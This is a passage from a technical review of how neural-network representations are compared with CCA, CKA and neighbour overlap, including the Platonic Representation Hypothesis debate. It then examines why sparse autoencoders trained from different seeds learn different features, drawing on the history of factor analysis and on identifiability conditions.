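Chance correlations are hardest to avoid when data are scarce. Bykhovskaya and Gorin list neuroscience among the fields that use CCA, to link brain activity with behaviour, where each data point may be a person. With 200 people, 160 brain measurements and 20 symptom ratings, the formula gives a top correlation of 0.99 even if the measurements and ratings are independent. If researchers chose the 160 measurements from a larger set because they correlated with the symptoms, noise would push the value even higher.

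Even ten samples per dimension can be too few. In another simulation, Song and colleagues gave two 20-dimensional datasets three shared signals, with true correlations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. With 200 samples, the other 17 estimated canonical correlations were so far above zero that a plot of all 20 didn't show how many signals the datasets shared.

Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can run a network on as many inputs as they like. For two layers with 4,096 dimensions each, lowering the noise value to 0.28 takes about 200,000 inputs (50 per dimension), which is feasible for text. However, the best-known comparison of language and vision models used 1,024 inputs.

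### Centred kernel alignment

In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues criticised CCA for treating all networks as equivalent when their width exceeds the sample size. They also argued that linear maps matter, because a network trains differently after its activations have been stretched. As Klabunde and colleagues recount, they preferred measures that ignore only rotations and similar changes that preserve distances up to an overall scale. Their own measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), has this property. Its linear version leaves out the whitening:

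CKA = ‖Σ_AB‖² / (‖Σ_A‖ ‖Σ_B‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. Equivalently, it lists the dot products between all pairs of centred inputs in each network and takes the cosine between the two lists. On centred data it is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out.

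CCA and CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of networks. Suppose each network represents two unrelated quantities, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1, and the networks share only one of them. The table gives the similarity scores with unlimited data, with SVCCA keeping one component.

| Measure | Networks share the quantity with variance 100 | Networks share the quantity with variance 1 |
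|---|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Shared structure with low variance thus has almost no effect on CKA. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found directions for the order in which a model had learned its facts, and these directions contained 1.1% of the variance. Two networks could differ entirely in these directions and their CKA would hardly change.

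Whether a measure should ignore linear maps depends partly on how the networks were trained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse linear autoencoders, which compress each input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, two runs on the same data find the same subspace, so their canonical correlations are all 1. But each run stretches that subspace differently, depending on its random starting weights, so CKA stays below 1. CCA's invariance hides only this random difference. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the difference, so the distances between compressed inputs also agree across runs and the invariance isn't needed.

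CKA also has a chance value above zero. Shi and colleagues give its average when the inputs of one network are randomly re-paired with those of the other. It is √(D_A D_B)/(n − 1), where D is the effective dimension of each network's sample covariance, the squared sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For d directions with equal true variance, D in a large sample is about d/(1 + d/n), so the chance value of CKA is about

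(d/n) / (1 + d/n).

| Inputs per dimension | Top canonical correlation in noise | Linear CKA in noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.80 |

CKA therefore still works in principle when d exceeds n, but two wide networks can score 0.8 with nothing in common. Unlike CCA's chance value, CKA's depends on the covariance of the activations. In the earlier example with 96 high-variance directions and 4,000 low-variance ones, the true effective dimension is only about 170. With 1,024 inputs, the chance value would be 0.14, not the 0.80 calculated from width alone. A correction based only on width would be far too large for activations like these.

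Width also inflates the measured CKA of networks that are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove this for a simple model in which the true CKA is the same at every width. In that model, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as about 0.37 at d/n = 0.19 and about 0.92 at d/n = 8. These are the smallest and largest ratios in the comparison of language and vision models discussed next.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

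In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even when trained on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. To test it, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared their activations. The activations of more capable language models were more similar to those of the vision models.

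Their main measure was the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each image, they found the k other images with the closest activation vectors, did the same for the captions, and computed the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. In random data, this share averages k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024 images.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 image-caption pairs. They describe two reasons why raw scores might rise with model size. Larger models are usually wider, which raises the chance value of CKA. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 pairs, and chance inflates the highest of that many scores. In simulations with pure noise, the highest CKA rose as the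 number of layers grew from 2 to 128.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues use permutation calibration. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle in every layer. They then recompute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest. After several hundred shuffles, they take a threshold t that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. An observed score s becomes

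(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. A perfect score stays at 1. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, this formula recovers roughly 0.25 at both extremes of width. The procedure borrows from a 1993 method by Peter Westfall and Stanley Young for correcting the largest of many test statistics, which Gröger and colleagues cite along with Hotelling and the mathematics of noise correlations.

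The next table shows how strongly each score correlates with the language model's capability. The Procrustes score, which measures how closely a rotation can align one network's activations with the other's, covers 48 pairs of models, and the other scores cover all 204.

| Measure | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
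| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, but that models do converge on which inputs are close to each other. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern in video models.

Although the trend with capability disappears, all 204 pairs of models were still significantly more similar than shuffled pairs, by both CKA and shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 is also still a trend, though a weaker one. The original case for convergence relied little on CKA. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the trend that Huh and colleagues reported was limited to neighbour overlap, the measure that survives calibration.

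Gröger and colleagues add that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs are. They base this on a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, which showed no similarity beyond chance. This test is weak because, at its narrowest setting, two points at distance 1 contribute practically nothing (e⁻⁵⁰), so most comparisons may have had hardly any data to work with. The raw scores near 1 for all models also suggest this, since two tables that are zero everywhere except on the diagonal match perfectly.

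### Did calibration remove the trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the highest score over all layers can remove a real trend. The threshold t depends mostly on the layers with the largest effective dimension, because their chance values are highest, but the highest observed score may come from other layers. The following invented numbers show how this can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
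|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA over all layers | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance value in that layer | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance value in any layer | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Score calibrated with the layer's own chance value | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Score calibrated with the highest chance value | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The larger model is more similar to the vision model in the layer that matters, but its calibrated score is lower because another layer is noisier. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations alone. When they compared fixed middle or final layers, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

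The permutation test is still valid. The highest shuffled score is the right threshold for deciding whether any two layers are more similar than chance, but it is a poor zero point for measuring how similar they are. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result isn't a good solution either. Gröger and colleagues found that, in pure noise, this maximum still rises with the number of layers. It would be better to choose the layers using half of the inputs and measure their similarity on the other half.

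The result for debiased CKA is harder to explain. This version subtracts the chance value analytically. Shi and colleagues prove that after random re-pairing it averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Even the highest of several hundred such values should be close to zero, so calibration should barely change the scores. Yet the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Either the raw scores were so small that a tiny threshold mattered, or something other than chance similarity caused the drop.

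### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) challenged the Aristotelian hypothesis in a different way in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain why the two measures give contrasting results. To separate these explanations, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances. They built each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees share.

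After calibration, tree overlap rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs of models. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. When a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to 37%, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. With a tolerance ten times stricter, both fell to about 6%. Scores have to fall under a stricter rule, but the trend with capability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

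The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because tree overlap is mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it would close a loop that contains a longer link from the same input, and swapping the two would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that the language and vision models share. The remaining shared links are more numerous than chance would predict, but they did not establish a trend with model size among them.

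If one model's distances between inputs are an increasing function of another's, such as their square roots, both models have the same nearest neighbours and the same minimum spanning tree, but their CKA can be far below 1. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen when two models learn the same relation between inputs with different training objectives. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that two models differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

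What counts as "local" also depends on the number of inputs. The ten nearest of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, while the ten nearest of a million are the closest 0.001%. A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs when k stays fixed, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that a fixed k covers shorter distances as the set grows. In their tests, overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of inputs. The models may place the same broad group of captions near a given one but differ in which few are closest.

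Huh and colleagues do not appear to have replied to any of these papers. The closest thing to a defence comes from Shi and colleagues, who did not take part in the original work and argue only that global convergence is possible.

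## Sparse autoencoders that learn different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. If a network computes with a fixed set of features, two autoencoders trained on its activations should both find them.

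Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1930s, when the same test scores supported different lists of mental abilities equally well. The cause was an algebraic property of factor analysis called rotational indeterminacy. It also explains some of the disagreement between autoencoders, but probably less than the similarity between the two problems suggests.

### When two features count as the same

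A sparse autoencoder computes its code with an encoder and rebuilds the activation vector with a decoder:

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Each feature therefore has two vectors, a row of W that works like a probe and a column of D that is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the standard version, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty on the total size of z is called an L1 penalty. The newer TopK version keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and has no size penalty.

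The order of the features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them before comparing. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counts as shared if it gets the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15.

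In Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, 42% of 32,768 features were shared. Across nine runs, about 35% of an average run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in another run was unrelated, with a cosine of about 0.1. Wider dictionaries and larger k lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

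Earlier, however, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that standard autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned similar features from different seeds. Another kind of autoencoder in that study, trained only to preserve the model's output and not its activations, learned different features from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK ones, which is mostly consistent with the 2024 result for standard autoencoders.

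Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable. They matched decoder vectors one to one and averaged the absolute cosines of the pairs. TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M reached 0.80 on this measure, and about 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The 0.80 average conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because pairs that match only partly still raise the average and the measure ignores encoder vectors. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, worked on a different layer and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

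The studies disagree about which type is more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the standard version, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Rare features may explain some of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' TopK autoencoder, features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. The standard autoencoders had more of these rare features, which lowered their average.

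### The same fit from different factors

Factor analysis models a vector of observed scores as

h = Λf + e,

where f holds a few uncorrelated factors with variance 1, the matrix Λ holds the loadings (how strongly each score depends on each factor), and e is noise that is independent across scores. If Ψ is the diagonal covariance matrix of the noise, the covariance of the scores is

Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Now take any rotation matrix R, for which RRᵀ = I, and replace Λ by ΛR. The covariance doesn't change, because

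(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

The factors become Rᵀf, which are still uncorrelated with variance 1. So the covariance determines the subspace that the columns of Λ span, but not the axes within it.

Suppose four tests have the loadings in the middle column of this table. The last column gives the loadings after a 45-degree rotation.

| Test | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
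| Reading | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 0.6) | (0.42, 0.42) |
| Algebra | (0, 0.6) | (0.42, 0.42) |

Both sets of loadings imply a covariance of 0.64 between vocabulary and reading, 0.36 between arithmetic and algebra, and zero between any verbal test and any numerical test. The original loadings suggest a verbal ability and a numerical ability. The rotated loadings suggest a general ability that helps on every test, plus a second factor that separates people who do better on numerical tests from those who do better on verbal tests. If the factors and the noise are normally distributed, the mean and covariance determine the distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish the two sets of loadings.

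Linear autoencoders have the same freedom. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers a decoder W with perpendicular unit columns, which reconstructs an input h as WWᵀh. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is a rotation, leaves every reconstruction unchanged but changes the code from z = Wᵀh to Qᵀz. A probe that uses the whole code loses no information, but interpreting individual entries gives different results.

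### Choosing axes by sparsity

Thurstone preferred the rotation with the most zeros in the loadings, so that each test depends on only a few of the factors. He called this simple structure. In the example, this criterion selects the original loadings, where half the entries are zero. Thurstone rotated by hand and checked plots of one factor against another, looking for points that formed two streaks through the origin, one along each axis. He advised caution if the points filled a circle instead.

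Henry Kaiser turned the idea into a formula in 1958. His varimax method squares the loadings, computes the variance of the squares within each column, and picks the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances. The sum is large when a column contains a few big loadings and many near zero. The original loadings above give a sum of 0.135 and the rotated ones give 0.010. No rotation angle gives a sum larger than 0.135.

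Researchers continued to disagree about whether axes chosen this way are real. Thurstone complained in 1947 of "a storm of protest from the statisticians", and Spearman was among the objectors. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin formalised the objection by showing that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are normally distributed. Textbooks have since repeated this result but also recommended rotation because it makes factors easier to interpret.

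Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the objection holds only if the factors are normally distributed. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, independent variables have a joint distribution that is unchanged by every rotation only if they are normal. If independent factors have any other distribution, their true axes affect the distribution of the data, though not its covariance.

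Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by its squared variance, shows how varimax can find this trace. It is 3 for a normal variable and higher for one that is usually near zero and occasionally large. If two independent factors both have kurtosis κ, turning the axes by an angle θ gives scores with kurtosis

3 + (κ − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

For factors that are zero 90% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, the kurtosis κ is 10. At 45 degrees to the true axes it falls to 6.5, so the true axes are those with the highest kurtosis. For normal factors it is 3 at every angle. Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to the scores from PCA, where it in effect maximises kurtosis, and prove that it recovers independent factors up to order and sign if their kurtosis is above 3. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always,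 meets this condition, so looking for zeros, as Thurstone did, tests whether the axes can be recovered. In data on which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the principal components showed slanted streaks, and varimax aligned them with the axes.

*Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines how varimax can fail as the kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows. The argument also relies on independence, which is a strong assumption. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) gives the example of 24 mental tests that depend on four correlated abilities (spatial, verbal, speed and memory). A method that keeps its axes at right angles may blur these abilities. Promax typically starts from the varimax solution and lets the axes tilt, according to *Perspectives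 on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026).

Sparse autoencoder features easily meet the condition on zeros. With 64 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature is zero on more than 99% of tokens. The decoder's columns can point at any angle to one another, as in promax. Sparsity should therefore remove most of the freedom to rotate, which makes it more puzzling that autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different features.

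### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

The largest study of this disagreement is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, on the same billion tokens in the same order. For each feature, they calculated the reappearance rate, which is the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The rate averaged about 0.75.

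Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. About half were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This matching rule is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features match the same one, but switching to one-to-one matching made almost no difference.

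Stable features were active more often than unstable ones, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. A language model's explanations of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words that begin with "wr", while a typical stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

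Unstable features also contributed less to reconstruction and next-word prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next word when using it. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, which more than made up for the difference in frequency, but removing the stable features still did much more damage on both measures.

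With longer training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder mattered more. The next table compares types at the same layer and with the same number of features. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets weights below it to zero.

| Type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
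|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty nearly eliminates unstable features but reduces accuracy. In TopK autoencoders, increasing k, the number of active features, improves accuracy but lowers stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger values of k on Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. The share of stable features fell from 64% at k = 64 to only 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, half as many features are active as there are dimensions, so the code is hardly sparse and the axes should again be almost unconstrained. But training had also gone badly, since 69% of the features at k = 256 never fired. Among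 those that did, about 16% were stable.

### Subspaces that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that different seeds often pick different axes within the same region of activation space. They call this basis ambiguity, which is the same thing as rotational indeterminacy in factor analysis. Neither they nor Paulo and Belrose cite any work on factor analysis, so this appears to be a rediscovery. Song and colleagues, however, took their consistency measure from a related field, independent component analysis. Rohe and Zeng note that researchers in that field had themselves rediscovered Maxwell's theorem and some of the methods of factor analysis.

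Two measurements support the proposal. The decoder vectors of unstable features have an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions they fill) of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the subspaces recur across runs. The r directions that best summarise the unstable features in one run captured nearly as much of those in another.

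However, 59–65% of 768 dimensions is about 450 to 500, which is not a small block. Recurring subspaces are also weaker evidence of rotation than they appear. Suppose the unstable features in every run were random draws from the same distribution, which favours some directions over others. Each run has about 1,600 of these features, enough for its leading subspace to reflect the favoured directions, so the leading subspaces would agree between runs even though the individual features were noise. Ruling this out would require comparing the observed overlap with the overlap between sets of random directions drawn from a similarly uneven distribution.

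Gerasimov and colleagues also used synthetic data to show that the mechanism can work. They created 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK autoencoders with k = 8 to recover the features. The generic features reappeared across seeds almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

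Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation for that 25%. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If each run had spread 20 features over the plane at random, a given feature would have a neighbour within 46 degrees in another run with probability

1 − (1 − 91/360)²⁰ ≈ 0.997.

Almost all of them would have counted as reappearing. The low rate suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or that the runs assigned few features to it. The features' poor match to the true ones suggests the same, since a direction in the plane could hardly be far from all 20 true directions. The autoencoders thus seem to have recovered the plane only in part.

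A further test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows another difference from factor analysis. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of the other features and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features in the plane than the autoencoder's features were. The data therefore contained information about the true axes that training had not used. In factor analysis with normally distributed factors, the data contain no such information. The test requires knowing the number of features in the plane, so it isn't yet a practical method.

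### When sparsity leaves a choice

Sparsity usually distinguishes between rotated dictionaries. Suppose a single feature represents an activation vector with weight 1. If we rotate that feature and a perpendicular one by 45 degrees, representing the same activation takes both features, each with a weight of size 0.71. The L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41, and a TopK autoencoder with k = 1 can't represent the activation exactly.

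The choice of directions is again arbitrary if the activations have no preferred axes. Suppose a concept such as the time of day places activations evenly around a circle, and the dictionary covers the circle with eight evenly spaced features. Rotating all eight by the same angle changes the code for each activation but not the average error or the average penalty. This is exactly the rotation problem in factor analysis, and it arises whichever kind of sparsity we use. Adding features doesn't determine the angles either. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, under an L1 penalty, adding features at new angles inside such a subspace is never worse than adding copies of the existing ones.

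TopK leaves a choice even along a single line. In the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous activation values put 70–99.9% of the variance along the first principal component, as Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Call this direction v and let u be any direction perpendicular to it. One feature along v with weight s reconstructs the component sv. So do two features at 60 degrees to v, on opposite sides,

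v/2 + 0.87u and v/2 − 0.87u,

each with weight s, because the parts along u cancel. Two active features fit easily into a budget of 64, so TopK has no reason to prefer the single feature. The L1 penalty does, because the pair doubles the total weight. And since u is arbitrary, each seed can choose a different one.

This appears to happen in practice. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In five strongly affected models, an average of 43.5–48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing one member of such a group leaves the others' sideways parts uncancelled, and in four models this effect accounted for 88–100% of the damage from removing top-50 features. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to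 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

That qualifies Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features matter little. The features that together rebuild the first component make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample of unstable features contains few of them. Delisle and Tan also found that, across the whole dictionary, more important features were slightly more reproducible. But researchers tracing how a model computes something often pick the features ranked most important, and most of those may depend on the random seed. Removing the first component before training, and adding it back afterwards, raised the share of matched top-50 features to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

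Lim and colleagues' results fit the rotation account less well. They expected features with many close neighbours in the dictionary to be unstable, since a crowded region seems to offer more choice of axes. Instead, crowding predicted stability, with an AUROC of 0.82. A stable feature and its partner in another run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the next-closest candidate was at most 0.03. This shows that the stable matches are genuine. Rotation could still explain the unstable features despite their low crowding, because hundreds of features can share a 450-dimensional subspace without any two being close.

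### Ambiguity or poor training

Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to local minima. The training loss has many, and different starting weights lead to different ones. Some of these minima may be worse solutions than others, whereas under rotational indeterminacy the solutions are all equally good, so better training can't settle which one to use.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reported 200 training runs on artificial data with known features that tend to occur together. No autoencoder recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned features typically had cosines of only 0.5–0.7 with the true ones, and the codes had about ten times too many active features. The runs covered 10 of 165 planned settings, so other settings may work better.

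The size of the dictionary can also cause disagreement. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 160 features on artificial data that had 80 true ones. The dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features but 0.77 with each other. Each run had 80 spare features, and nothing in the data determined where they should point. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether the number is well defined, so we can't easily tell how much of the disagreement between dictionaries trained on real models comes from spare features.

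Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started new autoencoders from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training, these autoencoders explained nearly as much variance as the originals. Some of their features drifted towards less reproducible directions during this training. Stable and unstable dictionaries therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well, as we would expect if the objective doesn't strongly favour either. If poor training were the main cause of the instability, the unstable dictionaries should reconstruct activations worse.

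In a more direct test, Delisle and Tan started one feature exactly along the first principal component of GPT-2's activations and let training change it. The share of top-50 features with a match in another run rose from 5.5% to 68%, but reconstruction, which training optimises, got worse, with the unexplained share of the remaining variance growing from 14.9% to 16.5%.

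## What makes a dictionary and its codes unique

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers know several conditions under which a sparse model has a single best solution. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used these conditions to redesign the sparse autoencoder in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They want the autoencoder to be identifiable, meaning that two runs on the same activations agree on both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. This definition covers only agreement between runs, because nobody has a language model's true features to compare with.

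### Independent sources and sparse codes

Independent component analysis assumes that each activation vector is a mixture h = As, where the entries of s are statistically independent sources and A is an invertible matrix. Whitening determines A up to a rotation, and independence then fixes the rotation. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that this works if at most one source is normally distributed. The limit is one because two normal sources can be rotated together and remain independent, like normal factors in factor analysis.

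Barez and colleagues list the independence assumption as a weakness of this method. The method also allows at most d sources, which is too few for most sparse autoencoders. When D has more than d columns, some nonzero vector v satisfies Dv = 0, so the codes z and z + v give the same activation even if we know D exactly.

Sparsity can remove this freedom. Suppose two codes z and z′ give the same activation and each has at most k nonzero entries. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent, then z = z′. If some set of 2k columns is dependent and weights can be negative, we can split the set in two and get different codes for the same activation. Any set of more than d columns is dependent, so this guarantee requires k to be at most d/2. Lim and colleagues trained autoencoders exactly at this limit, with k = 256 in 512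 dimensions, and very few of the features were stable.

Linear independence is too weak a condition when reconstruction is imperfect, because two almost parallel columns are independent but nearly interchangeable. The restricted isometry property, from research on recovering signals from few measurements, is stronger. It requires that for every code with at most 2k nonzero entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

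for some δ below 1. If two codes with at most k nonzero entries both reconstruct h to within a distance ε, their reconstructions differ by at most 2ε, and the lower bound gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Codes that reconstruct an activation well must then be similar.

### One dictionary, two codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs can learn exactly the same dictionary and still use different codes. The simplest case has two active features per input and four features in one plane:

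d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89).

The activation (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also about 0.75(d₃ + d₄). One encoder can therefore use the first two features and another the last two, with the same reconstruction and sparsity. Their dictionaries match exactly, so a researcher who compared only the dictionaries would miss the difference in codes.

The theorem establishes only that such dictionaries exist. In the proof, all the features lie in a k-dimensional space, which is very different from what autoencoders learn on language models. Nelson and colleagues also note that the result was already well known in sparse coding research.

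### Factor scores

A similar problem arose in psychology in 1928, when Edwin Wilson reviewed a book by Spearman on intelligence and pointed out that more than one set of scores could serve as Spearman's general factor. This problem differs from rotation because it remains even if we know all the loadings.

Take a model with a single factor f of variance 1. The best linear prediction of f from the test scores, f̂, has variance R², the share of the factor's variance that the tests explain. The rest of the factor is uncorrelated with every test. We can therefore generate random numbers s with variance 1, unrelated to the tests, and define

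f₁ = f̂ + √(1 − R²) s and f₂ = f̂ − √(1 − R²) s.

Both sets of scores have variance 1 and the right correlation with every test. They also satisfy the model if we count the part of the tests they leave unexplained as noise. The correlation between them is R² − (1 − R²) = 2R² − 1, the lowest possible for two valid sets of scores. In 1955, Louis Guttman proposed this minimum as a measure of indeterminacy.

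For p tests with the same loading λ, R² = pλ²/(1 − λ² + pλ²). The table gives results for λ = 0.6. The last column shows how many people would be above average on one set of scores but below average on the other, assuming normal distributions.

| Tests | R² | Lowest correlation | People on opposite sides of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 48% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 25% |
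| 100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 8% |

According to software documentation from the Personality Project, researchers rarely report this indeterminacy, although specialists have known about it for almost a century. Specialists also disagree about what it means. In the 1980s David Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity and can be expressed as a probability distribution. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* objects that this describes the problem without solving it. The most plausible scores, f̂, still have variance R² instead of 1, so they don't satisfy the model.

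Factor scores and sparse codes are ambiguous for different reasons. In factor analysis, we can change a person's score slightly and attribute the difference to noise in their test results, so the possible scores form a continuum. Adding tests of the same factors makes the scores more certain, and without noise they would normally be exact if there were fewer factors than tests. Sparse codes can be ambiguous even without noise, because different small sets of features can produce the same activation. The possible codes are then separate alternatives rather than a continuum. Sparse codes become more certain when the features overlap less.

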